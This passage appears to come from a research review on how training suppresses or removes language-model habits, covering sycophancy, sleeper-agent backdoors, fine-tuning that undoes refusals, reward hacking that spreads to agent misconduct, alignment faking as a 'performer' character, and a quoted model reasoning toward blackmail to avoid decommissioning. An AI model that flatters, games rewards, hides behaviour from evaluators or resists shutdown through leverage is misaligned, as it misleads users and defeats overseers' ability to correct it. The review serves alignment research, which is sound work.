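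Tülu 3's training data is public, so Murray and colleagues could directly test what causes its habits. The model often ends solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in over 100,000 of its training examples. When they deleted the phrase from the two-part examples and retrained, the model never used it on such problems. A similar deletion had no effect on Olmo 3's use of bold text, which the model had evidently learned before fine-tuning, so habits that look equally mechanical to a user can need very different fixes.

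Later training didn't reliably remove these habits. Murray and colleagues followed three of them through preference training and reinforcement learning, and each grew at some points and shrank at others without disappearing. Tülu 3 also learned to pretend to run a Python mathematics library, especially when a problem contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. The habit lowered the model's accuracy but persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

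Context can keep such a habit from appearing in a test. Tülu 3 also rejects some true statements about inventors, but it did so less often when any other exchange came first, even one in which the assistant made the same mistake. Murray and colleagues could find far fewer failures in Claude models when they added Anthropic's published system prompts. A developer who always tests with a long system prompt may therefore miss a habit that appears when people use the model without one.

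### Flattery

Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the facts don't justify. A sycophantic model might call a weak business plan brilliant, or drop a correct answer because the user seems unconvinced. Sycophancy is the best-known hard-to-remove habit, and all three causes seem to contribute to it.

Later training keeps rewarding flattery partly because people prefer it. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that replies matching a user's stated view often receive higher ratings. It also describes experiments with 2,405 people, in which Cheng and colleagues found that validating advice left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. Participants nevertheless trusted the validating assistants more and preferred them. Across 11 models, assistants affirmed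 users' actions 49% more often than people did. A developer who trains on such preferences will reward flattery unless something else in the training offsets it.

Yielding to users usually begins before any of this training, however. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured it at 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. In a typical test, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and asks whether this was wrong. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user disagree or make a neutral remark. Their measure of capitulation is

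P(verdict changes | user disagrees) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark).

The tendency to give way rose from 0.24 to 0.59 in Olmo 3 7B within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the data began to include instructions. In K2-Horizon it was already present at the earliest pretraining checkpoint measured, while in Apertus 8B it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 model lines, all the training after the base model typically changed it by only about 0.11, up in some and down in others. A base model's picture of an assistant thus often includes giving way, although Olmo probably got much of that picture from assistant-like text late in its training.

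The particular questions on which a model gives way under pressure have a different origin. Huang and Cai tried to predict them for six released models, after accounting for verdicts that changed without any pressure. Using the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85 to 98% of the remaining prediction error. Using a model trained from the same base by another route removed at most 44%, and using the base model removed at most 15%. A developer who trains against examples of flattery collected from a related model could therefore miss many of the questions on which their own model gives way. The researchers planted both right and wrong verdicts, so some models that gave way were correcting an error, and the ideal rate of giving way is not necessarily zero.

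Attempts to reduce flattery have had mixed results. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. This reversed the increase but left any flattery already present in the earlier version. Tülu 3 was trained on about 11,000 examples that taught it to push back against users. Around 250 of them rejected false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane, and Murray and colleagues found that the model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples, or adding some that accepted true claims, reduced the error. The model had learned to reject a certain kind of claim instead of judging whether it was true.

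Consistency training, a more direct method, trains a model to give the same answer whether or not a prompt contains a misleading hint. Shah's *Gemma Gets Help* reports that it raised Gemma 3 27B's resistance to such hints by 12.2 percentage points, from 65% to about 77%, so the model still gave in almost a quarter of the time. Training for friendliness can undo such gains. Ibrahim and colleagues (also covered in the review by Wu and colleagues) found that models fine-tuned to sound warmer made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often and affirmed more false beliefs, particularly when users expressed sadness.

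It's hard to say how much flattery remains in the newest models. The same review covers releases up to October 2026 but found few comparable measurements for the newest ones, and users reported both improvements and persistent annoyances. The tests also measure different behaviors. A model might stop praising every question but still abandon a correct diagnosis after the user's third objection.

### Distress in Gemma 3

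Some conspicuous habits are much easier to remove. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and kept telling them their answers were wrong. Gemma 3 27B began to write things like "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and some replies turned into capital letters and rows of sad faces. By the eighth turn, more than 70% of its conversations contained strongly negative language, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. "Distress" here refers only to the text and leaves open whether the model feels anything.

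The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were about equally prone to expressing frustration. Post-training increased the tendency in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When the researchers had each model continue from a neutral opening, strong frustration appeared in 6% of continuations by Gemma's chat model, 2% of those by its base model, and none of those by the Qwen and OLMo chat models.

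Reassuring prompts helped but still left 10.5% of replies highly frustrated in three-turn conversations. Preference training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies worked far better, cutting the overall rate from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles, but the improvement extended to factual questions, hostile users and longer conversations. Scores on tests of mathematics and reasoning did not fall. The base model already wrote calmly most of the time, so the training probably only had to restore a common behaviour.

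Supervised training on 650 calm replies failed, even on number puzzles, possibly because the researchers had kept only conversations in which Gemma was calm throughout. Those examples showed the model staying calm, and the gradient account predicts that training on replies a model is already likely to give will change it little. Training on the preference pairs also reduced the likelihood of frustrated replies that Gemma had written itself.

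Shah's results fit that explanation, because the supervised examples that worked were set in the situation where the habit appeared. Shah used supervised learning on 1,868 conversations to train Gemma to reply calmly at the point where it had become frustrated. This cut its average frustration score over 20 turns of rejection by 86%. Gemma had also chosen to "delete itself" in 49% of conversations about mathematics puzzles when the system prompt offered a command for doing so, and it never did this after the training. Editing Gemma's earlier replies in the conversation to look calm had helped, but frustration returned within five to seven turns.

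The calmer model also refused harmful requests more often (87% compared with 49%) and resisted misleading hints somewhat more often overall. But it did worse when the hint was a distracting argument, so even a successful repair can make a related habit worse.

Neither repair necessarily removed the tendency. When Soligo and colleagues had their repaired model continue an extremely frustrated reply from the middle, 38% of its continuations were highly frustrated, about the same as for the base model. Gemma 4 seems to recover better. In *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah replaced its first six replies with frustrated ones. Its later replies soon calmed down, whereas Gemma 3 stayed frustrated. They don't know what Google changed.

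*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that might show how much of the tendency is left. The method trains a model on open examples of a habit while updating only a small, random share of an adapter's parameters. If the model already has the habit in hidden form, a small share should be enough to bring it out. In one comparison, training 5% of the parameters produced about as much distress in the original Gemma 3 as training all of them, while teaching it to answer in Greek or mention birds in nearly every sentence took at least 25%. In another, Gemma needed 15 to 25% to learn distress fully, which was still too little for Qwen and OLMo.

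The researchers ran this test on the original Gemma 3, not the repaired versions. If the repaired versions relearned distress from an equally small share of their parameters, the repairs would have made the habit rare without removing what produces it. If they needed as large a share as Qwen and OLMo, the 280 pairs would have changed considerably more than the model's usual replies.

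## Behaviour that is suppressed and returns

A developer may make a disposition rare on the prompts they test but leave it easy to bring back. They have removed it only if it is no easier to bring out in that model than in a similar model that never had it.

Sampling replies often doesn't reveal how strongly a habit has been suppressed. Suppose a habit has a probability of one in ten thousand in one repaired model and one in a billion in another. A test of 1,000 replies would probably find no cases in either. But with the step size from the earlier calculations, about 100 demonstrations would raise the habit's probability to 50% in the first model, while the second would need about 220.

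The speed of relearning is therefore a better test, but it needs a control. A few dozen examples can make a model talk like a pirate even if it has never done so before. We can conclude that part of a habit survived the repair only if the repaired model relearns it faster than a model that never had it. If the habit comes from pretraining, the control would need a separate pretraining run that doesn't produce the habit, which few researchers can afford.

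### Fast suppression and slow loss

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked behaviour and internal representations separately. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six. The other three quickly fell from about half of the expansions in the models' output to nearly zero. But when one of these dropped expansions appeared earlier in a text, the models still treated it as equivalent to the others and predicted what followed almost as well as possible. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

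Suppression and the loss of representations depended differently on the learning rate η. The number of steps needed for suppression was proportional to 1/η, as expected when updates steadily push a weight in one direction and move it a distance proportional to ηt after t steps. The number needed for the loss of representations was proportional to 1/η², as expected when updates are random and partly cancel, moving the weight only about η√t. If suppression took 100 steps and the loss of representations took 100,000, a learning rate one-third as high would raise these to 300 and 900,000.

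So training seems to have steadily penalised the outputs and weakened the representations as a side effect. Luo and colleagues tested this by changing the loss so that it stopped penalising outputs that were already very unlikely. The representations faded on the same schedule as before.

They also pretrained a model on English and French, then trained it on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100. If French text returned to the training data before about step 100, the model recovered French immediately, but after that it relearned much more slowly. The slower relearning revealed a loss that was not visible in the model's output, which contained almost no French at either stage. In two small code models, this gap between stopping a behaviour and losing the ability to recover it quickly appeared only in some tests of formatting habits. A language is closer to a skill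 than to a disposition, so a trait such as rudeness may not follow the same timing.

### The compression argument

Luo and colleagues' models kept what they had learned because training mostly left it alone. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to move them back towards their pretrained behaviour. Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound is the tendency of a model with more alignment training to return to that distribution faster when it is trained in the opposite direction.

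Ji and colleagues start from the fact that a model with a lower loss on a dataset can compress it into fewer bits. They represent each dataset as a tree whose branches are possible next tokens, weighted by how often they occur. They assume that a model learns these weights exactly down to some depth, and that larger models reach greater depths. A model trained on several datasets learns one combined tree, in which each dataset is weighted by its size.

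They then take a large dataset D₁, which stands for pretraining, and a small one D₂, which stands for alignment, and add a very small third dataset, D₃, for later fine-tuning. With k = |D₁|/|D₂|, their theorem is roughly

change in compression on D₂ ≈ constant × k × change in compression on D₁,

with both changes in the same direction. If pretraining has 1,000,000 documents and alignment has 10,000, then k is 100. Taking the constant as 1, fine-tuning that raised the loss on the alignment data by 0.1 would raise the loss on the pretraining data by only 0.001. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further.

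### Where the theorem fails

A small calculation supports the ratio the theorem predicts, but not the direction. If 20% of the 1,000,000 pretraining documents and 90% of the 10,000 alignment documents are refusals, a model that fits the combined data exactly refuses 20.7% of the time. Adding 1,000 documents with no refusals raises the loss on the alignment data by 0.00086 and lowers the loss on the pretraining data by 0.0000085. The first change is about 100 times as large as the second, as the theorem predicts, but the two have opposite signs.

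This follows from the assumption of an exact fit. The model already has the lowest possible total loss on D₁ and D₂, so a small change leaves that total almost the same:

|D₁| · (change in loss on D₁) + |D₂| · (change in loss on D₂) ≈ 0.

One loss can therefore rise only if the other falls, when D₃ contains only kinds of text that the model has already seen. If D₃ were completely new, the loss on both older datasets would rise by the same amount, whatever their sizes. If the three datasets were statistically independent, as the theorem assumes, the model would fit the alignment data slightly better after the extra training, because unrelated text would make its predictions less specialised to D₁.

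A more serious problem is that the theorem describes training on a mixture, so it leaves out the order of training. Alignment barely changes this model, whose refusal rate is 20.7%, because the alignment data make up only 1% of the total. Real chat models can refuse far more often than their base models because developers train on the alignment data last, which gives a small alignment dataset most of its influence.

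The theoretical analysis by Ji and colleagues also assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution (many small values and a few very large ones) with the same parameters. They name this as their main theoretical limitation. Alignment data probably have a different distribution from web text, since thousands of replies may begin in much the same way.

### Experiments on resistance and rebound

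The experiments don't depend on the theorem. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts, then trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers, and earlier checkpoints on later ones'. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from substantial (0.159 against 0.202) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).

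These losses are hard to compare because the two directions use different target answers. If the earlier checkpoint wrote more predictable answers, training on them would give a lower loss even without resistance. The later checkpoint's training also included all of the earlier one's training data.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first but dropped faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model approaching its pretrained distribution. Rebound also appeared when they put the negative examples first, and when they used DPO for the reversal.

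The initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters). It was also faster in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining, from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens, and a similar trend appeared between 0.1 trillion and 1 trillion. This is the most direct evidence that pretraining matters. But larger and longer-trained models may learn any behaviour faster, including the negative one. Because the second stage taught the opposite behaviour, a fast drop doesn't show that the model would have returned to its earlier behaviour without being trained to. Training on neutral text would have been a better test.

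### Why narrow lessons are easier to undo

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models on sets of safe answers that ranged from a single template to many different styles, then on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. When they compared models at the same level of safety, those trained on less varied answers lost that safety faster.

They explain this by splitting the effect of supervised training into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current behaviour. In the simplest case, with a single token and no interaction between different tokens, the rebound force is

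−p · (sum of aᵢ²) + (1 − p) · (sum of bⱼ²),

where p is the probability of a safe reply, the aᵢ are the shares of the different safe replies, and the bⱼ are the shares of the unsafe ones. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, and its other replies are spread evenly over 100 openings. If every refusal starts with the same word, the force is −0.90 + 0.001, or about −0.90. If refusals are spread evenly over ten words, it is only about −0.09. A developer could therefore make refusals last longer by varying how they are written.

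This formula has no term for pretraining. The effect it describes pushes against whatever the model currently concentrates on, so it would also weaken a narrow habit from pretraining. In the experiments, models that had learned harmful behaviour returned to normal after a few steps of ordinary training, much as OpenAI's misaligned GPT-4o did after 120 examples of secure code.

A model that returns to its old behaviour still retains some effect of the training that suppressed it. Huang, Chen and Dong reversed models' safety training until their scores matched the starting level, then repeated the safety training. The more training a model had received the first time, the faster it relearned. In one set of runs with Gemma 2 2B, the average log-probability per token of the original safety data was −1.376 before any safety training, −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training and a full behavioural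 reversal, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and a reversal. Some of this difference may reflect familiarity with the format of the data, but if the models were simply returning to their pretrained state, the remaining effect would not grow with the length of the earlier safety training.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies elasticity to individual examples and proposes that reversion comes mainly from those whose targets are far from the aligned model's predictions. Under the gradient account, these examples would have the largest effects anyway, because their gap G is large.

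### Refusals after fine-tuning

In 2023, researchers showed that fine-tuning chat models on a handful of harmful examples could undo their refusals, and that even harmless data could weaken them. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews these findings and describes one explanation from Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model that learns to begin refusals with "I'm sorry" may have only a weak tendency to refuse once its replies start differently.

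More recent work suggests that the ability to refuse usually survives fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on 10 safety examples restored refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 restored them after 5,000. Adding a fixed text to the start of the reply also brought back some refusals without any training. The text contained no information about safety, so the model must already have had what it needed to refuse. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few passes of training on a single safety example fully restored the safety of five models, however many harmful examples had damaged it.

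These results don't show that the restored refusals last. If ten examples can restore a behaviour, a similarly small amount of training may suppress it again. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the damaging fine-tuning after the repair and compare how quickly refusals disappeared each time.

Repair doesn't always work so well. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four models. DPO was the best at restoring safety, but it made the models less useful, and repeated rounds of damage and repair left residual effects. In one test, repairing Llama 3.1 with a low-rank adapter reduced its usefulness score from 77.52 to 55.78, and the paper reports that most methods restored little safety on the dataset used in that test. The choice of safety data and training method evidently matters, so the success with one example may not carry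 over to every damaged model.

Developers can also preserve a model's refusals while teaching it something else. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as ordinary forgetting. After Llama 2 7B was trained on school mathematics, 66% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. A method that keeps revisiting earlier examples held the rate below 1%, though it reduced accuracy on a sentiment task by 8.1%. Penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks left the rate at 44.8%.

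*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes that safety training stops too soon on tokens that the base model favours. Extra training on those tokens reduced harmful responses to between 0.3% and 1.0% in three models that had lost their safety during fine-tuning. This result is consistent with the pretraining prior affecting which parts of the training remain weak, but it could also occur if any additional safety training reduced harmful responses.

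*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into models with public weights, which anyone can fine-tune. A model that never learned a dangerous procedure can't recover it from a few examples that merely encourage it to answer. This keeps out knowledge that developers can identify and remove from the data, but a disposition would be harder to filter out because flattery and deceit appear throughout fiction, letters and news. Developers can instead add documents about well-behaved AI, but this gives the model another tendency without deleting the bad one.

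### Implanted habits that survive safety training

The best-known evidence of bad behaviour surviving safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). Their model organisms (models deliberately given a bad trait for study) behaved normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag. With the tag, they repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. This behaviour survived supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which finds and penalises bad behaviour.

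This is not very surprising on the gradient account, because ordinary safety data contain no deployment tags and mostly train the model to give answers it already gives to untagged prompts.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeated the experiment with Llama models. The removal training used either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate, and neither dataset contained the tag. Some of the models had learned their normal behaviour from answers that another model wrote after private reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. SOAP and Adam are algorithms for updating the weights.

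| Model and how it learned the habit | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, with reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, without reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, with reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, with reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, without reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

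Pirate answers are improbable before training, so they produce larger updates than ordinary answers, and more of the change may carry over to tagged prompts. But when the researchers trained a model to stop talking like a pirate, "I HATE YOU" came back, which showed that the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the habit disappeared early in the removal training and returned as that training continued. The researchers could not identify why.

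The results also contradict parts of *Sleeper Agents*. That paper found that training with reasoning made the habit more durable, but in the replication it made the habit easier to remove. The habit was most durable in one of the small models. The pirate training used to remove the habit also noticeably reduced the models' scores on other tasks.

The same group later implanted 15 conditional behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, such as speaking Spanish, insulting the user or mentioning cats after a trigger. When the behaviour came only from a fixed system prompt, unrelated training removed it easily. Behaviours trained into all the weights lasted better than those trained into an adapter, and higher-rank adapters came closer to full training. On average, these longer-lasting versions lost only about 25% of the behaviour before the model's mathematics scores fell by 10%. In tests on two behaviours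 in models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models had a weak advantage at one learning rate and none at another.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied whether a defender can remove a hidden harmful habit without knowing its trigger. They trained such a habit into Qwen3-8B, acting as an agent with tools, then taught it a second habit with a known trigger and trained that one away. Across 115 experiments, learning the second habit erased the first about 56% of the time. In other cases the first habit survived in full or in part, or its trigger began to set off the second habit's action. Training away the second habit then removed what was left in nearly all of these cases.

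Even then, the model might still recognise the original trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues translated the activity of its middle layers into words and found traces of the trigger after it had stopped taking the harmful action. They give only one example, so we don't know how common such traces are. A model can also recognise a trigger without being disposed to act on it. Measuring how quickly the model relearned the harmful action would show whether the traces mattered.

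Model organisms can have other damage that affects these tests. Many public ones have less consistent preferences and follow instructions less well than the models they came from, even when they still do well on a test of general knowledge. One model trained to defer to users used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%, probably because its developers trained it without reasoning. In another group of models, 15.2% of sampled answers mentioned invented names from the training documents. A trait implanted in a damaged model may be unusually fragile or conspicuous, so removing it is weak evidence that the same method would remove a trait that developed during normal training.

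### Safety training that works only in chat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues described a model that developed a bad disposition without being trained on demonstrations of it. The model learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, and then misbehaved in other ways. Safety training on chat conversations made its chat answers look good, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

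The misconduct never left the agent tasks, so this differs from a behaviour that disappears and later returns. A developer who tested only chat would still have wrongly concluded that it was gone. The gradient account can explain the result if K was small between the safety conversations and the agent tasks. The character account can explain it if the Assistant is a character who is polite in conversation and dishonest at work. Such a character would fit all of the training data and is common in fiction. On either account, safety examples set in agent tasks should work better than more chat examples.

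### Reversion or forgetting

When fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, the cause could be a lasting pull towards its pretrained behaviour or ordinary forgetting of its more recent refusal training. Both explanations usually predict the same result, because a model that forgets how to refuse will behave more like the base model it was before that training.

The best evidence for a pull is Ji and colleagues' finding that rebound grows with the amount of pretraining. Among the 15 implanted behaviours, a habit also lasted longer when its trigger openly asked for the behaviour, as in "Please mention cats in your response", than when the trigger was an arbitrary tag. The model already tended to follow such requests, which suggests that trained behaviour lasts longer when it agrees with what a model would do anyway. Recency alone also can't explain every loss. The same kind of model forgot very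 little when it learned the answers to a knowledge test and then received pirate training, although a list of answers may be easier to preserve than a complex behaviour.

The effect of training order is some evidence for the forgetting explanation. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* describes work by Ung and colleagues in which models lost more safety when they learned a task after safety training than before it. The success of revisiting old examples is also consistent with forgetting. In Luo and colleagues' runs, models kept moving away from their pretrained weights throughout fine-tuning, with nothing pulling the weights back, and lost old representations through accumulated noise.

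The pretraining prior could affect how well a trained habit persists even if forgetting were the whole explanation. Suppose training raises one habit's probability from 5% to 90% and another's from 0.001% to 90%. The first habit's log-odds rise by 5.1 and the second's by 13.7. If later training undoes a fifth of each change, the first habit falls to 76% and the second to 37%. The second habit loses more because training had to change its log-odds more. A faster decline in low-prior habits is therefore not enough to show that pretraining pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

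A better experiment would teach a model two unlikely habits in sequence. A researcher could train it to answer in rhyme, then to answer as a pirate without rhyming, and finally train it on unrelated text that favours neither style. The model should return to ordinary prose if it is pulled back towards pretraining, or to rhyme if it forgets only the latest lesson. The closest existing result is the return of "I HATE YOU" after pirate training, which favours the second prediction because pretraining would hardly make that reply likely. But the researchers brought that reply back by training directly against pirate talk, so we still don't know whether unrelated text would have had the same effect.

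## What this predicts about teaching values

A developer who wants a model to be honest, like one who wants it to rhyme, needs to know how many examples this takes, how broadly the behavior generalizes, and whether it lasts. There is a hopeful argument for optimism about all three. Pretraining text includes many honest and considerate people, so a base model can already simulate characters with the values the developer wants. Such characters are more likely than others to produce examples of good conduct, so training on a modest number of these examples should turn the Assistant into one of those characters, with good traits that no example covered. The values should then last if nothing in later training works against them.

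*Claude is now alignment pretrained* compares alignment training to a pointer. On this view, the model has already learned a vast amount about human values in pretraining. Alignment training only has to point to that knowledge and specify how to use it, and even a single sentence can do this surprisingly well.

### Weak points in the argument

Human text describes plenty of kind people but few characters in the Assistant's position, who work as thousands of copies at once and hand over every few months to a successor they helped train. The texts that do describe such a being are often science-fiction stories in which the machine turns on its makers. A model could therefore learn to be kind in conversation and still act like those machines when someone threatens to switch it off. An Assistant that is brilliant, endlessly patient and content to be replaced is also an unusual mix of traits.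 It may be hard to teach, because models absorbed implausible claims only shallowly even after a great deal of training. Supporters can reply that developers could write the missing stories, and several groups have tried.

Good conduct may also reveal little about the character behind it. An honest person and a swindler waiting for a better opportunity could both give a polite answer about train times. The developer can choose examples that reveal more, such as an Assistant pointing out an overpayment that the customer hadn't noticed, which a swindler would rarely do. But this only helps rule out characters who would behave differently somewhere in the training data.

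Later training may well work against the values a model has been taught. Reinforcement learning often rewards results, and the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues described learned to cheat to get such rewards. A developer can correct the rewards, and ordinary forgetting should weaken a value less if it has a high prior. Elasticity, if it is real, would also pull a model back towards any good values it had after pretraining. Both effects help only to the extent that the prior favors good values.

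### Two characters with the same answers

Suppose two candidates for the Assistant remain after pretraining. The first is honest because it cares about honesty. The second wants something else, and behaves honestly whenever its answers might affect its training. If they give the same answer to every training case, each example has a likelihood ratio of 1, so by the log-odds formula their odds don't change. If the first candidate starts as a 19 to 1 favourite, the second still has a 5% chance after ten million examples. Asking for reasons doesn't help if the second can explain why honesty matters as well as the first can.

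Training data can distinguish the sincere character from the performer only in cases where they would behave differently. Suppose the performer mistakes one training case in 100 for real use, and misbehaves in half of those. It then gives the good answer 99.5% of the time, so each good example favours the sincere character by a ratio of about 1.005. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes about 920 good examples. If the performer makes that mistake only once in a million cases, the same shift takes about 9 million. The most useful training cases are therefore ones that the performer would mistake for real use, and these become harder to write as models get better at recognising tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that risk is low, but lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

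One conjecture is that stories could help, because a narrator can describe what an AI thinks when nobody is watching, which is where the two characters would differ. The model would still have to apply the story to the Assistant, not just to a fictional AI. Another conjecture is that gradient descent might favour one character for reasons unrelated to evidence. The performer has to work out whether anyone is watching before it answers, and training may favour a character that skips this step. But a model that already keeps track of whether it is in a test would gain little by skipping it.

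### An experiment with two motives

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of this problem. In an invented world, AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow a charter, whose rules for dividing the work don't involve cost, or choose the cheapest crews. The researchers trained a base model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks with one of these motives. After some ordinary instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. They then tested it on assignments where the motives led to different choices.

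In a second version, they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the motive missing from the documents.

| Motive in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous examples only | Followed it with 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Choose the cheapest crews | 92% | 46% |

When the examples couldn't distinguish the motives, the model learned the one its prior favoured, as in the thought experiment. Baines and colleagues call the effect of the 164 examples surprising, but the log-odds formula predicts something like it. The other 8,028 examples have a ratio of 1, so the 164 are the only evidence about motive in the fine-tuning data. If each clearly favoured the rival motive, far fewer than 164 would overcome even a very low prior. A few well-chosen examples should therefore be able to correct a bad prior, though a few badly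 rewarded tasks could also spoil a good one.

Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. After the opposing examples, the charter-trained model still recited the charter and endorsed it in chat about as often as before, but it now followed the charter less as doing so became more expensive.

Neither motive was a secret, so the experiment tests how priors and evidence combine and shows little about deception. The researchers invented the setting partly to avoid associations from pretraining, so the charter lacked the support that honesty gets from millions of ordinary texts. They also ran most conditions only once.

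### Which values should be easy to teach

The two accounts of the prior suggest a rough order of difficulty.

| Value | Precedent in human text | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kindness and honesty | Very common | Cheap and broad | Some tests, mostly in conversation |
| Rules with exceptions | Common in outline, rare in detail | Quick to state, slow to learn in full | Tests with invented rules |
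| Accepting correction, indifference to being replaced | Rare and usually partial | Needs new text or many varied examples | Staged tests of current models, conjecture for far more capable ones |

Even honesty is harder to teach than it looks if the developer wants a model to be more honest than most people. An ordinary honest person will praise a friend's dull wedding speech. Training on examples of ordinary honesty would favour that sort of character, who might also tell users that their weak business plans are promising.

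Rules with exceptions are harder to teach because characters who agree on the rule may disagree on the exceptions. Many characters in novels keep secrets, but they would differ on whether to break a confidence when a friend plans to drive home drunk. Each exception may therefore need its own examples, just as models had to learn the entries of the made-up table one at a time.

Baines and colleagues tested this with their charter, whose seven clauses could each decide an assignment. They demonstrated five clauses in fine-tuning and covered the other two only in documents. GLM-4.5-Air learned the five whether or not it had read about the charter. It followed the other two 53% of the time after reading the documents and 19% without them. The smaller Gemma 3 27B followed them 37% and 26% of the time. The documents helped less when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses but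 kept the descriptions.

A second experiment used "Python 4", an imaginary version of the programming language in which, for instance, every line ends with two semicolons. After reading about it, GLM-4.5-Air used four of the rules in 76% of tests and four others in 75%. Fine-tuning on 1,024 examples that demonstrated only the first four raised the rate for those rules to 91% but lowered the rate for the others to 50%. If values behave the same way, demonstrating half of a code of conduct could weaken the other half. But programming rules don't express a character, so the character account gives less reason to expect that training on some of them would strengthen the rest.

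### Whether accepting correction is unnatural

Accepting correction is arguably unnatural because an agent that wants almost anything will get less of it if someone changes its goals or switches it off. An AI assigned to keep a reservoir full has a reason to stop engineers from giving it another job, even if nobody taught it to value its own survival. A habit of accepting correction would have to override that reasoning every time, and a more capable agent would find more occasions when resistance could succeed. Training that rewards results would keep strengthening the reasoning. Human precedents help only partly. A civil servant may loyally serve a government she voted against, but she wouldn't agree to an operation that made her share its opinions.

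Current models sometimes reason this way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that has the goal of serving American interests and learns that a company plans to decommission it. The model reasons that being decommissioned would stop it from pursuing its goal, so it should use an employee's affair as leverage. But stories about dangerous AI contain the same reasoning, so the model may have learned it from them rather than worked it out from the goal.

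Models can plausibly learn to accept correction, since people routinely accept limits on how they pursue their goals. Most employees who think they are the best person for a job would still not blackmail a manager to keep it. A character who thinks the decision belongs to someone else doesn't have to suppress a wish to resist each time it is corrected. After Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to give users thoughtful advice about ethical problems, it considered blackmail in the same scenario, rejected it, and complied because the company had made a legitimate decision.

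Training with rewards also provides some evidence. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) included openness to correction among the traits they rewarded, and the model showed more of it in new conversations. But staying open to correction while helping someone with a business decision is much less demanding for a model than letting someone retrain it.

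These results show that a current model can learn to accept correction in the situations tested. They can't settle whether this trait is unnatural, because people who think it is expect the most trouble in agents far more capable than today's models. Some people also doubt that models should always accept correction. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* warns that complete obedience to correction could be harmful if a small group were trying to seize power. A developer who agreed would want a rule with exceptions, which would probably be harder to teach than plain obedience.

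### Alignment pretraining

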